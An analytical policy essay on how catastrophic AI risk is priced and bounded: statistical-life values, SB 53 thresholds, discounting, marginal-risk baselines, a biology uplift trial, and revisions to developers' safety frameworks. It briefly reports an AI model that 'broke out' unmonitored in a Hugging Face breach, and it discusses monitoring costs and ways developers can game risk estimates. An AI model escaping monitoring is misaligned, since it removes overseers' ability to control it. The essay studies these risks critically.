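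The Department of Transportation acknowledges that the value of a statistical life doesn't work when a person faces a large risk of death, because people have limited money. At $14.1 million per death, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying would have to pay $1.41 million to remove that risk. But an AI model usually poses only a small risk to each person. In the earlier example of a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 300,000 Americans, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year, worth about $4.2 billion, or $12 per American. This calculation values those deaths the same as 300 deaths in separate car crashes, with no extra weight for killing many people at once.

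### What 50 people and $1 billion imply

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act pair $1 billion with 50 people, which implies $20 million per person. The RAISE Act originally paired the same sum with 100 people, which implies $10 million per person. The agencies' central values lie between these two ratios, and both ratios fall within HHS's range, so neither pairing looks unreasonable.

But the ratio is only suggestive. The two figures are alternatives, and a legislature can list two kinds of disaster without considering them equally bad. When New York adopted California's figures, its ratio doubled from $10 million to $20 million per person, but there is no sign that legislators had changed their view of what a life is worth.

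The 50 people can also include those with serious injuries, which agencies value at much less than deaths. The Department of Transportation values an injury as a fraction of a death, based on how much healthy life the victim loses. A "serious" injury counts as 0.105 of a death, a "severe" one as 0.266 and a "critical" one as 0.593.

At $14.2 million per death, 51 serious injuries come to about $76 million. The chemical attack in the earlier example, which killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage, comes to about $1.47 billion. That is 19 times as much, yet the attack would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds, while the 51 injuries would meet the one for casualties. Lawmakers could avoid this by adding deaths, weighted injuries and damage into a single total. A developer would then have a reason to dispute every weight, because the weights would help determine whether an event crossed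 the threshold.

### Property damage and lost business

Two past incidents show how much can depend on what counts as "property". Neither is known to have involved an AI model, so they test only the damage figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House had assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to rebuild its network of about 45,000 computers.

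NotPetya would exceed the $1 billion figure if property damage made up more than a tenth of the White House total. The ruined machines and data would probably count, because SB 53 covers tangible and intangible property. Lost sales are harder to fit into the definition. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, but its policies expressly covered corruption of data and software. Property policies also often pay for business lost as a result of damage, while SB 53 has no clause covering such losses.

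The CrowdStrike outage is a harder case. On 19 July 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. But the computers worked again once technicians removed the faulty file, so there was very little to repair or replace.

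If property damage covers only what has to be repaired or replaced, the outage caused almost none. If it includes loss of use, the total could be several billion dollars. During the pandemic, most American courts that considered a similar question held that businesses forced to close had not suffered "physical" loss or damage under their insurance policies. SB 53 doesn't use the word "physical", so a court might read it more broadly. Until one does, a developer could describe a model capable of causing such an outage as almost harmless to property.

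CrowdStrike's shares also fell by 11 percent that day, reducing the company's market value by roughly $9 billion. The FRONTIER Act excludes this kind of loss, but SB 53 does not.

An analyst who counts lost business must also decide whether to measure the loss to individual firms or to the economy as a whole. Delta Air Lines said the outage had cost it about $500 million, but some of its passengers flew with other airlines, whose gains partly offset Delta's loss. Similarly, if criminals steal $1 billion, the victims lose the full amount, but an economist may treat most of it as a transfer to the thieves.

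### Delayed harm and extinction

Agencies usually give less weight to harm the later it occurs, a practice called discounting. A harm of D dollars that occurs in t years has a present value of:

D / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate. If an AI-designed poison caused 100 cancer deaths thirty years from now, they would count as 41 deaths today at a rate of 3 percent and as 13 at 7 percent. HHS partly offsets this by raising the value of a statistical life by about 1.1 percent a year, in line with expected growth in earnings. That would bring the totals to about 57 and 18.

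Over centuries, the discount rate matters more than the size of the disaster. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) calculates that a trillion dollars of harm 500 years from now is worth slightly more than $25 today at a rate of 5 percent. At 2 percent, it would be worth about $50 million. The usual argument for discounting is that money invested now will grow, so society can set aside less today to pay for a later loss. That argument is weaker for deaths, because nobody can invest lives, and weaker still for a catastrophe that destroys the economy where the money would have grown.

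Livermore argues that a sum of individual deaths cannot capture the harm of extinction, which would also prevent all future lives. Pricing the deaths of about 8.2 billion people at $14.1 million each gives roughly $116 quadrillion, or about a thousand years of the world's current output. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation might recover from the first war.

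Someone who believes that people who never exist lose nothing would put the harm of extinction much closer to the combined harm of the individual deaths. A survey of wages cannot settle this disagreement, but the answer could determine whether a small chance of extinction outweighs a model's benefits, because counting even a few future generations would multiply the estimated loss.

### The social cost of carbon

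The social cost of carbon is an official estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Analysts run computer models of the climate and the economy with and without the extra ton, then discount the additional damage in each future year and add it up. Like the risk from an AI model, this damage is uncertain, spread across the world and partly borne by people who aren't yet alive.

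The US government adopted its first common estimate in 2010 and has since changed it several times. The values below are for a ton emitted in 2020, in roughly comparable dollars.

| Administration | Value per ton | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (2016 update) | About $50 | 3% | Worldwide |
| First Trump | About $7 | 3% | United States only |
| First Trump, alternative | About $1 | 7% | United States only |
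| Biden (2021 interim value) | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Biden (EPA's 2023 value) | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Second Trump | None | None | None |

The first Trump administration cut the value from about $50 to $7 by counting only damage within the United States. It then cut the value to about $1 by raising the discount rate to 7 percent. Neither change depended on new evidence about the climate. The Biden administration's increase to $190 was partly scientific, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had updated its models. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the older models gave $76 and the newer ones $120. Most of the remaining increase came from lowering the discount rate.

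Supporters of counting only domestic damage argue that Americans pay for American rules, so the rules should be worth their cost to Americans. Supporters of counting global damage reply that if every country ignored the damage it did abroad, all of them would emit too much. Advocates of a 7 percent discount rate compare a rule with the return on the private investment it displaces, while advocates of 2 percent point to the low long-term return on safe government bonds.

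The value placed on a ton of emissions can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a rule would cut emissions by a million tons at a cost of $30 million. Its benefits would be worth about $50 million under Obama, at most $7 million in Trump's first term and $190 million by the end of Biden's term. The rule would pass under Obama, fail in Trump's first term and pass easily by the end of Biden's term.

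In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates and withdrew its work. That May, the White House told agencies in a memorandum to stop putting a price on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly required it. On 12 February 2026, the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the basis for many of its climate rules. Environmental and health groups sued six days later, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026).

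Circular A-4, the general guidance on cost-benefit analysis, has become partisan too. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) describes the 2003 version as a neutral framework that administrations of both parties had used for two decades. He argues that the Biden administration's revision made it easier for rules to pass, and that any Republican administration would probably have revoked it, as Trump's did.

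An AI law that required regulators to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk would be open to the same changes. An administration that favoured rapid development could count only American deaths and use a high discount rate, and a model that had failed the test might then pass. Congress could prevent this by specifying in the statute which deaths count and what discount rate to use, but a bad choice would then be harder to correct.

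### The EPA's decision on air pollution

The EPA has also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in the economic analysis for its rule on gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which it published on 15 January. EPA (2026) says it will keep estimating emissions in tons but will not price their health effects until it is "confident enough in the modeling".

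The EPA's text is limited to the two pollutants and still describes their effects. Some accounts overstated the decision, including Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026), which described the rule as eliminating the agency's cost-benefit analysis of human health. An EPA spokesperson insisted that not monetising the effects "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" them, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). In May, EPA head Lee Zeldin told members of Congress that the agency was working on a new way to put a number on health benefits, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reported.

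The change is still large, because the EPA says reductions in fine particles and ozone had provided most, if not all, of the monetised benefits of many air rules. The agency argues that its single estimates gave a false sense of precision, especially when it multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. Such an average doesn't account for how many people live downwind or how local weather affects the chemistry.

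That is a good reason to publish a range, but a weak one for publishing no dollar value. The EPA didn't apply the same standard to costs. It calculated that the turbine rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million through 2032, at a discount rate of 3 percent. That estimate depends on companies building two to four of a certain type of efficient turbine every five years, a number the EPA itself calls uncertain. The EPA reports the rule's effect on nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, only in tons, so someone who reads only the dollar totals will see a saving and no health effects.

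The EPA did much the same when it repealed limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants in February. It estimated savings of $69 million to $78 million a year and put no dollar value on the health effects, according to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Environmental groups and several states have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. The turbine rule also faces challenges there, from environmental groups and the oil and gas industry.

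The law may not require a dollar value. In LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said the agency must consider costs and benefits but may choose how. He added that a sophisticated analysis has to try to express both in money. In a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), senators objected that even if the benefits are uncertain, they are certainly "not zero". A federal appeals court used almost the same words in 2008, when it rejected a fuel economy rule that gave no value to cutting carbon emissions.

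### The case against pricing harm

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling reject the practice of pricing deaths, injuries and damage. They argue that health and life have no meaningful price, because a government cannot use the extra pay a worker accepts for a slightly riskier job to decide how much harm companies may inflict on others. They also argue that discounting trivialises harm to future generations, and that adding everything together hides who is harmed and who profits. In their view, the totals look objective but conceal political choices, and tend to leave out harms that analysts cannot price.

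In a 2005 study with Rachel Massey, they also concluded that the cost-benefit methods then in use would probably have counted against some of the most successful environmental decisions of earlier decades, including the removal of lead from petrol. At the time of those decisions, analysts could not yet have put a number on much of the benefit.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that refusing to price a harm only hides the valuation. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost $100 million and prevent ten expected deaths each year. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost has implicitly valued preventing each death at less than $10 million. Publishing the value at least lets the public object to it. The Department of Transportation recommends a similar calculation, in which analysts work out the value per life at which a rule would break even.

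The EPA's decision supports part of each argument. As Ackerman and Heinzerling warned, the harm was left out of the totals once it had no price. But the agency had chosen to remove that price, and it kept its estimate of the costs in dollars. When only the costs are in dollars, leaving the harm unpriced favours whoever has to pay for reducing it. An AI developer could do the same by putting a dollar value on the medical discoveries its model might speed up while describing the risk of an engineered epidemic only in words.

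An AI law doesn't have to express every harm in dollars. A limit on the yearly chance of 50 deaths counts deaths directly, so a regulator can enforce it without deciding what each one is worth. Dollar values become hard to avoid when the law also requires judging whether a safeguard is worth its cost, or whether a model's benefits justify its risk.

### Catastrophes that nobody has to assess

Better valuation would achieve little if no agency had to do a cost-benefit analysis. Livermore, a legal scholar, argues that catastrophic risks escape such analysis mainly for this reason. After deciding to write a rule, an agency analyses its costs and benefits. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews the analysis, and courts may examine it later. If the agency never proposes a rule, the office usually has nothing to review, even if the rule would have been valuable.

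For example, a rule that cost $1 billion a year and eliminated a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 300,000 deaths would prevent expected losses of about $4.2 billion a year. It would easily pass a cost-benefit test under existing methods, but an agency would have to propose it first.

Livermore considers it a caricature to say that agencies constantly try to regulate too much. If they did, this arrangement would do little harm, because reviewers could block the bad rules. But agencies need time and political support to write a rule and defend it in court, while they rarely have to justify doing nothing. He thinks they are especially likely to neglect catastrophes because responsibility is often unclear, most of the potential victims are foreigners or not yet born, and people reason badly about small probabilities. When he wrote in 2022, no agency had taken a leading role on advanced AI.

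He proposes that the White House office lead a regular government-wide review to look for catastrophic risks that the government could reduce at a reasonable cost. The office has done similar work before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies public letters urging them to act, including one that called for food labels to show trans fat. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, which led to several hundred proposed changes.

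Livermore is persuasive about inaction, but the social cost of carbon suggests he underrates how much the choice of method matters. A rule that seemed worthwhile at a discount rate of 2 percent might fail the review at 7 percent, and the office leading the review would answer to the president. He also drafted his proposal as an executive order, which the next president could revoke. A statute would be harder to undo, but it would have to pass Congress.

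## Choosing the baseline, and rules that let the line move

A count of deaths or dollars measures how bad a disaster would be, but not how much of the danger comes from one particular model. Developers usually isolate that part by estimating a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

The estimates of risk with and without the model have to cover the same kind of harm over the same period. If a model raises a yearly risk from 10 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000, its marginal risk is 2 in 100,000, or 20 percent of the baseline. Only one of the two situations will ever exist, so an analyst has to imagine the other, and her assumptions about it strongly affect the marginal risk she calculates.

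### Four baselines

In this invented example, a new model brings the yearly chance of a chemical or biological attack that kills more than 50 people to 22 in 100,000.

| What attackers would use otherwise | Baseline risk per 100,000 | Added by the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only older tools | 10 | 12 | 120% |
| Today's internet search | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| The developer's previous model | 16 | 6 | 38% |
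| The best model already on the market | 20 | 2 | 10% |

If a rule allowed a 25 percent increase, the model would pass when compared with the best model on the market and fail when compared with any of the other three baselines. The risk to the public is 22 in 100,000 in every row.

A baseline without AI is the strictest of the four and the most stable. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind threshold that uses a "baseline without generative AI". This kind of baseline becomes harder to test against as it ages, because researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021 and will struggle to find students who have never used a chatbot.

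Internet search is an easier baseline to test against, because researchers can give one group a search engine and another group both a search engine and a model. This baseline rises slowly as scientists publish new methods and people post AI-written text.

The third baseline is the easiest for a developer to measure, because it can run the same tests on its old and new models. The fourth requires information the developer mostly lacks, such as how well a rival's safeguards hold up against determined attackers. The fourth baseline also treats a model that a rival could still withdraw the same as one that people have already downloaded.

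### Five releases that all pass

Comparing each model with its predecessor lets risk grow without limit. If a rule allows an increase of 25 percent over the previous model, and each of five releases adds 20 percent, all five pass. Starting from 10 in 100,000, the risk rises like this:

10 → 12 → 14.4 → 17.3 → 20.7 → 24.9

Five releases that each raise the risk by 20 percent multiply it by 1.2^5, to about 2.5 times its original level. A limit of 25 percent above the original level would have stopped the second release, which brings the total increase to 44 percent.

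This can happen without anyone cheating, but a developer could also exploit it. Two releases that each added 20 percent would pass, even if they came only a month apart, although a single release that added the same total of 44 percent would fail. Developers already have commercial reasons to release models in small steps. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models "more often than ever".

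Five companies could produce the same growth by taking turns. If each compared its model with the best one on the market, each could truthfully report that it had added only 20 percent.

A fixed baseline prevents the drift but creates another problem. A sixth release no more dangerous than the fifth would exceed the original level by 149 percent and fail, although blocking it would protect nobody while the fifth model stayed available. To reduce the risk, a regulator would have to require better safeguards on the older models too, or withdraw them.

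### The argument over marginal risk

The case for marginal risk is that a developer shouldn't have to answer for dangers that would exist without its model. A model that explains why bleach is hazardous, for example, repeats what is printed on the bottle. If a law counted every harm to which a model contributed in any way, developers would probably make their models refuse ordinary questions from chemists, doctors and people who defend computer networks, and attackers would find the same facts elsewhere. Marginal risk is also the right quantity for deciding whether to block one model while everything else stays the same, because it is the risk that blocking the model would remove.

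The objection is that everything else doesn't stay the same, since each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. The order of release can also determine which company is blamed. Two companies might release equally dangerous models on the same day, when either model alone would double the risk and the second adds nothing to the first. Each company could show that its own marginal risk is zero, given the other's model, even though the risk has doubled. The risk would return to its old level only if both models disappeared.

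This objection is stronger against a general rule than against a decision about a single model. An official considering one model has little control over its rivals. But a law applies to every developer in its reach, so legislators can compare the market with and without the law, including the rivals' models, which they can control. Models from countries the law can't reach, and models anyone can already download, belong in the baseline either way.

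### Baselines in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 sets a baseline without using the word. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if the public can get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (foundation models are general-purpose AI models). The baseline is therefore the internet without AI, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

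The barrier may fail, though, if somebody copies a chatbot's answer onto a public website, because the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The same answer from the next model might then fall under the exclusion, even though an AI model first produced it.

The exclusion also covers information but not help in using it. A model can look at a photograph of a failing cell culture and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook on growing human cells can't do. A developer might argue that every fact in the model's advice was public, and a court would have to decide whether scattered facts are "substantially similar" to advice that selects and applies them.

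The FRONTIER Act may set a weaker baseline, because its weapons clause covers assistance "that is not publicly available". Anyone can download an open model, so a developer could argue that whatever help it gives is publicly available. On that reading, one careless open release by a rival would shrink what the clause covers for everyone else.

SB 53's other test, whether a model will "materially contribute" to a harm, doesn't specify a baseline. A court could consider whether an attack would have happened without the model, and the developer could then reply that the attackers would have used another one. The court could instead consider only what the model did in the attack, which would make the availability of other models irrelevant. The second reading fits "contribute" better, because two things can both contribute to a harm that either could have caused alone. But the developer applies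 the test itself, long before any court does, and has an obvious interest in the first reading.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest public experiment in this field on AI and novices' laboratory skills used the internet baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

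The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

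Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end happens to match that of the earlier interval, which was for finishing the whole core sequence rather than a single typical task.

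A developer could accurately report that the trial found no significant uplift, since both intervals include 1 (no effect), and a critic could accurately report that it did not rule out an uplift of 2.6 times. If the limit were 25 percent above the baseline, the main result would pass, the combined estimate of about 40 percent would fail, and the upper end of either interval would fail by a wide margin.

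The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. More of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, except one. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

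That last detail matters because the measured uplift depends on the baseline. The AI group would probably have had a larger advantage over a control group with only textbooks, and a smaller one over a control group with 2024 models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so 2.62 is not an upper limit on the uplift from the more capable models released since.

### What companies count as severe harm

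OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are at least 40 times the one for people in California's SB 53 and at least 200 times the one for property. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not a severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

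OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same range for damage but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The later wording, "thousands", is clearer, but it may also have raised the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. It counted only harm that the model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred without it, so the definition already contained a baseline. By 2025, its threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them.

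Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for such weapons refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" but doesn't specify a number of deaths or dollars. Meta's February 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could produce a "catastrophic" outcome. Read literally, "uniquely" helps whoever releases second, because if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be the unique means of attack.

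The definition of severe harm also determines which dangers receive a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks because the risks did not meet its criteria. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly, such as the erosion of trust in elections. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. Signatories to Europe's Code of Practice, by contrast, have to consider harmful manipulation.

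### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

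These conditions exclude the crudest abuse, but they still let a developer weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stopped 80 percent, OpenAI could reduce its own to 85 percent. The share of attempts that succeed on its model would rise from 1 percent to 15 percent. OpenAI could argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since a determined attacker would already have gone to the rival. If several developers adopted the same clause, the safeguards of the least careful company would become the minimum for all of them.

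A less conspicuous part of the framework has no such conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when a rival's model influences that ordinary judgement. OpenAI measures a model's ability to help with biological weapons against a baseline fixed in 2021, but it can judge the safeguards against a baseline that changes as other models are released.

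Other companies have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

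### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had pledged to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

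Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The news site Transformer reported the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This would resemble the example of the five releases.

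Anthropic's argument has some force, because one company's pause protects the public only if others don't soon develop similar models. But the new condition depends on how far ahead the company is as well as on how dangerous its model is. Two evenly matched companies could each conclude that they lack a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

In August 2026 Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a reversal, since OpenAI had just slowed down and Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

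### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for safeguards, but critics disputed that the changes were an improvement. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company was quietly reducing its commitments. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published on thezvi, that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the standard for safeguards at the "High" level "super vague". The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no probability to that phrase.

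The 2025 framework had a firmer rule for its top level, "Critical". OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this need to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face attack, which involved a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023.

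OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Any rule that applies stricter precautions only above a capability threshold has this weakness, since a developer that underestimates a model will also take too few precautions with it.

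The company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also required monitoring for tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. This monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored. These changes made the company's practice stricter, so it would be unfair to describe them as moving the line to let a model through.

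But the written framework did not keep up. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework, without mentioning a new version. *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's precautions from research to release.

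Whether OpenAI followed its own halting rule is debatable. The rule required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and the company wrote new requirements for Astra while some work on it continued. OpenAI could say it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the Critical level. An outsider could reply that the company had chosen the standard, the date of the confirmation and the verdict.

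Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had made this objection to Google a year earlier, in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the critical level. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds.

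California's SB 53 gives the public some protection against silent revisions by requiring companies to justify changes, but a company can influence how much of its policy this requirement covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but it includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If the duty to justify changes applies only to the governance framework, OpenAI could weaken one of those additional practices without explaining why.

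OpenAI has since proposed limits that would also apply to its competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want common safety standards to restrict how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that companies could then take precautions without falling behind. Such limits would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses, but under the proposal they could still rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

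## How developers can shape the measured risk

Even when the limit and the baseline stay fixed, a developer can influence the estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that a company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable after all. But the company then has more to gain from a low estimate. It makes at least seven choices in producing the estimate, and it can make each in its own favour, either lawfully or abusively.

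| Choice | Lawful version | Abusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Leave one out for lack of data, and disclose this | Drop one after finding that it pushes the total over the limit |
| Experts | Ask the company's own staff, who know the model best | Pick people known to be optimistic |
| Tests | Set a modest budget and publish it | Test badly on purpose |
| Scoring | Follow a rule published beforehand | Pick whichever rule gives the lowest score |
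| Safeguards | Credit them with the attacks they stop in a demanding test | Test them only against attacks they are known to stop |
| Estimate reported | Publish a central estimate and its range | Commission several and publish the lowest |
| Timing | Assess the version that will go on sale | Assess an early version and release a stronger one |

### Scenarios

Suppose the limit is 20 in 100,000 per year, and analysts estimate the risks of four kinds of attack at 9, 7, 6 and 3 in 100,000. The total is 25, so the model fails. If they leave out the third kind, the total is 19 and the model passes. They may have a good reason, such as a lack of data, but the public faces the same danger either way.

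Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit but not that it meets one.

A definition can also exclude scenarios. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that Anthropic's first policy counted only disasters that a single model directly caused. Attackers might combine several models that each fall below the threshold, or a model might contribute to a disaster through a long chain of causes.

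Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much the choice of scenario can affect the measured risk. The company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that this ruled out only full automation, and that research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic needed to argue for it.

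These are disagreements about scope, and Anthropic stated its scope openly. No frontier developer is publicly known to have calculated a scenario's risk and then left that scenario out to meet a limit. But developers rarely publish numerical totals, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if one did.

### Experts

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent.

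Five of the 16 participants first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR considered this statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

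Contacting only the people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose four people misread a question, and two answer too high and two too low. If the company contacts only the two who answered too high, it corrects half of the mistakes, and every correction lowers the estimate. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five people it contacted hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people, because the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

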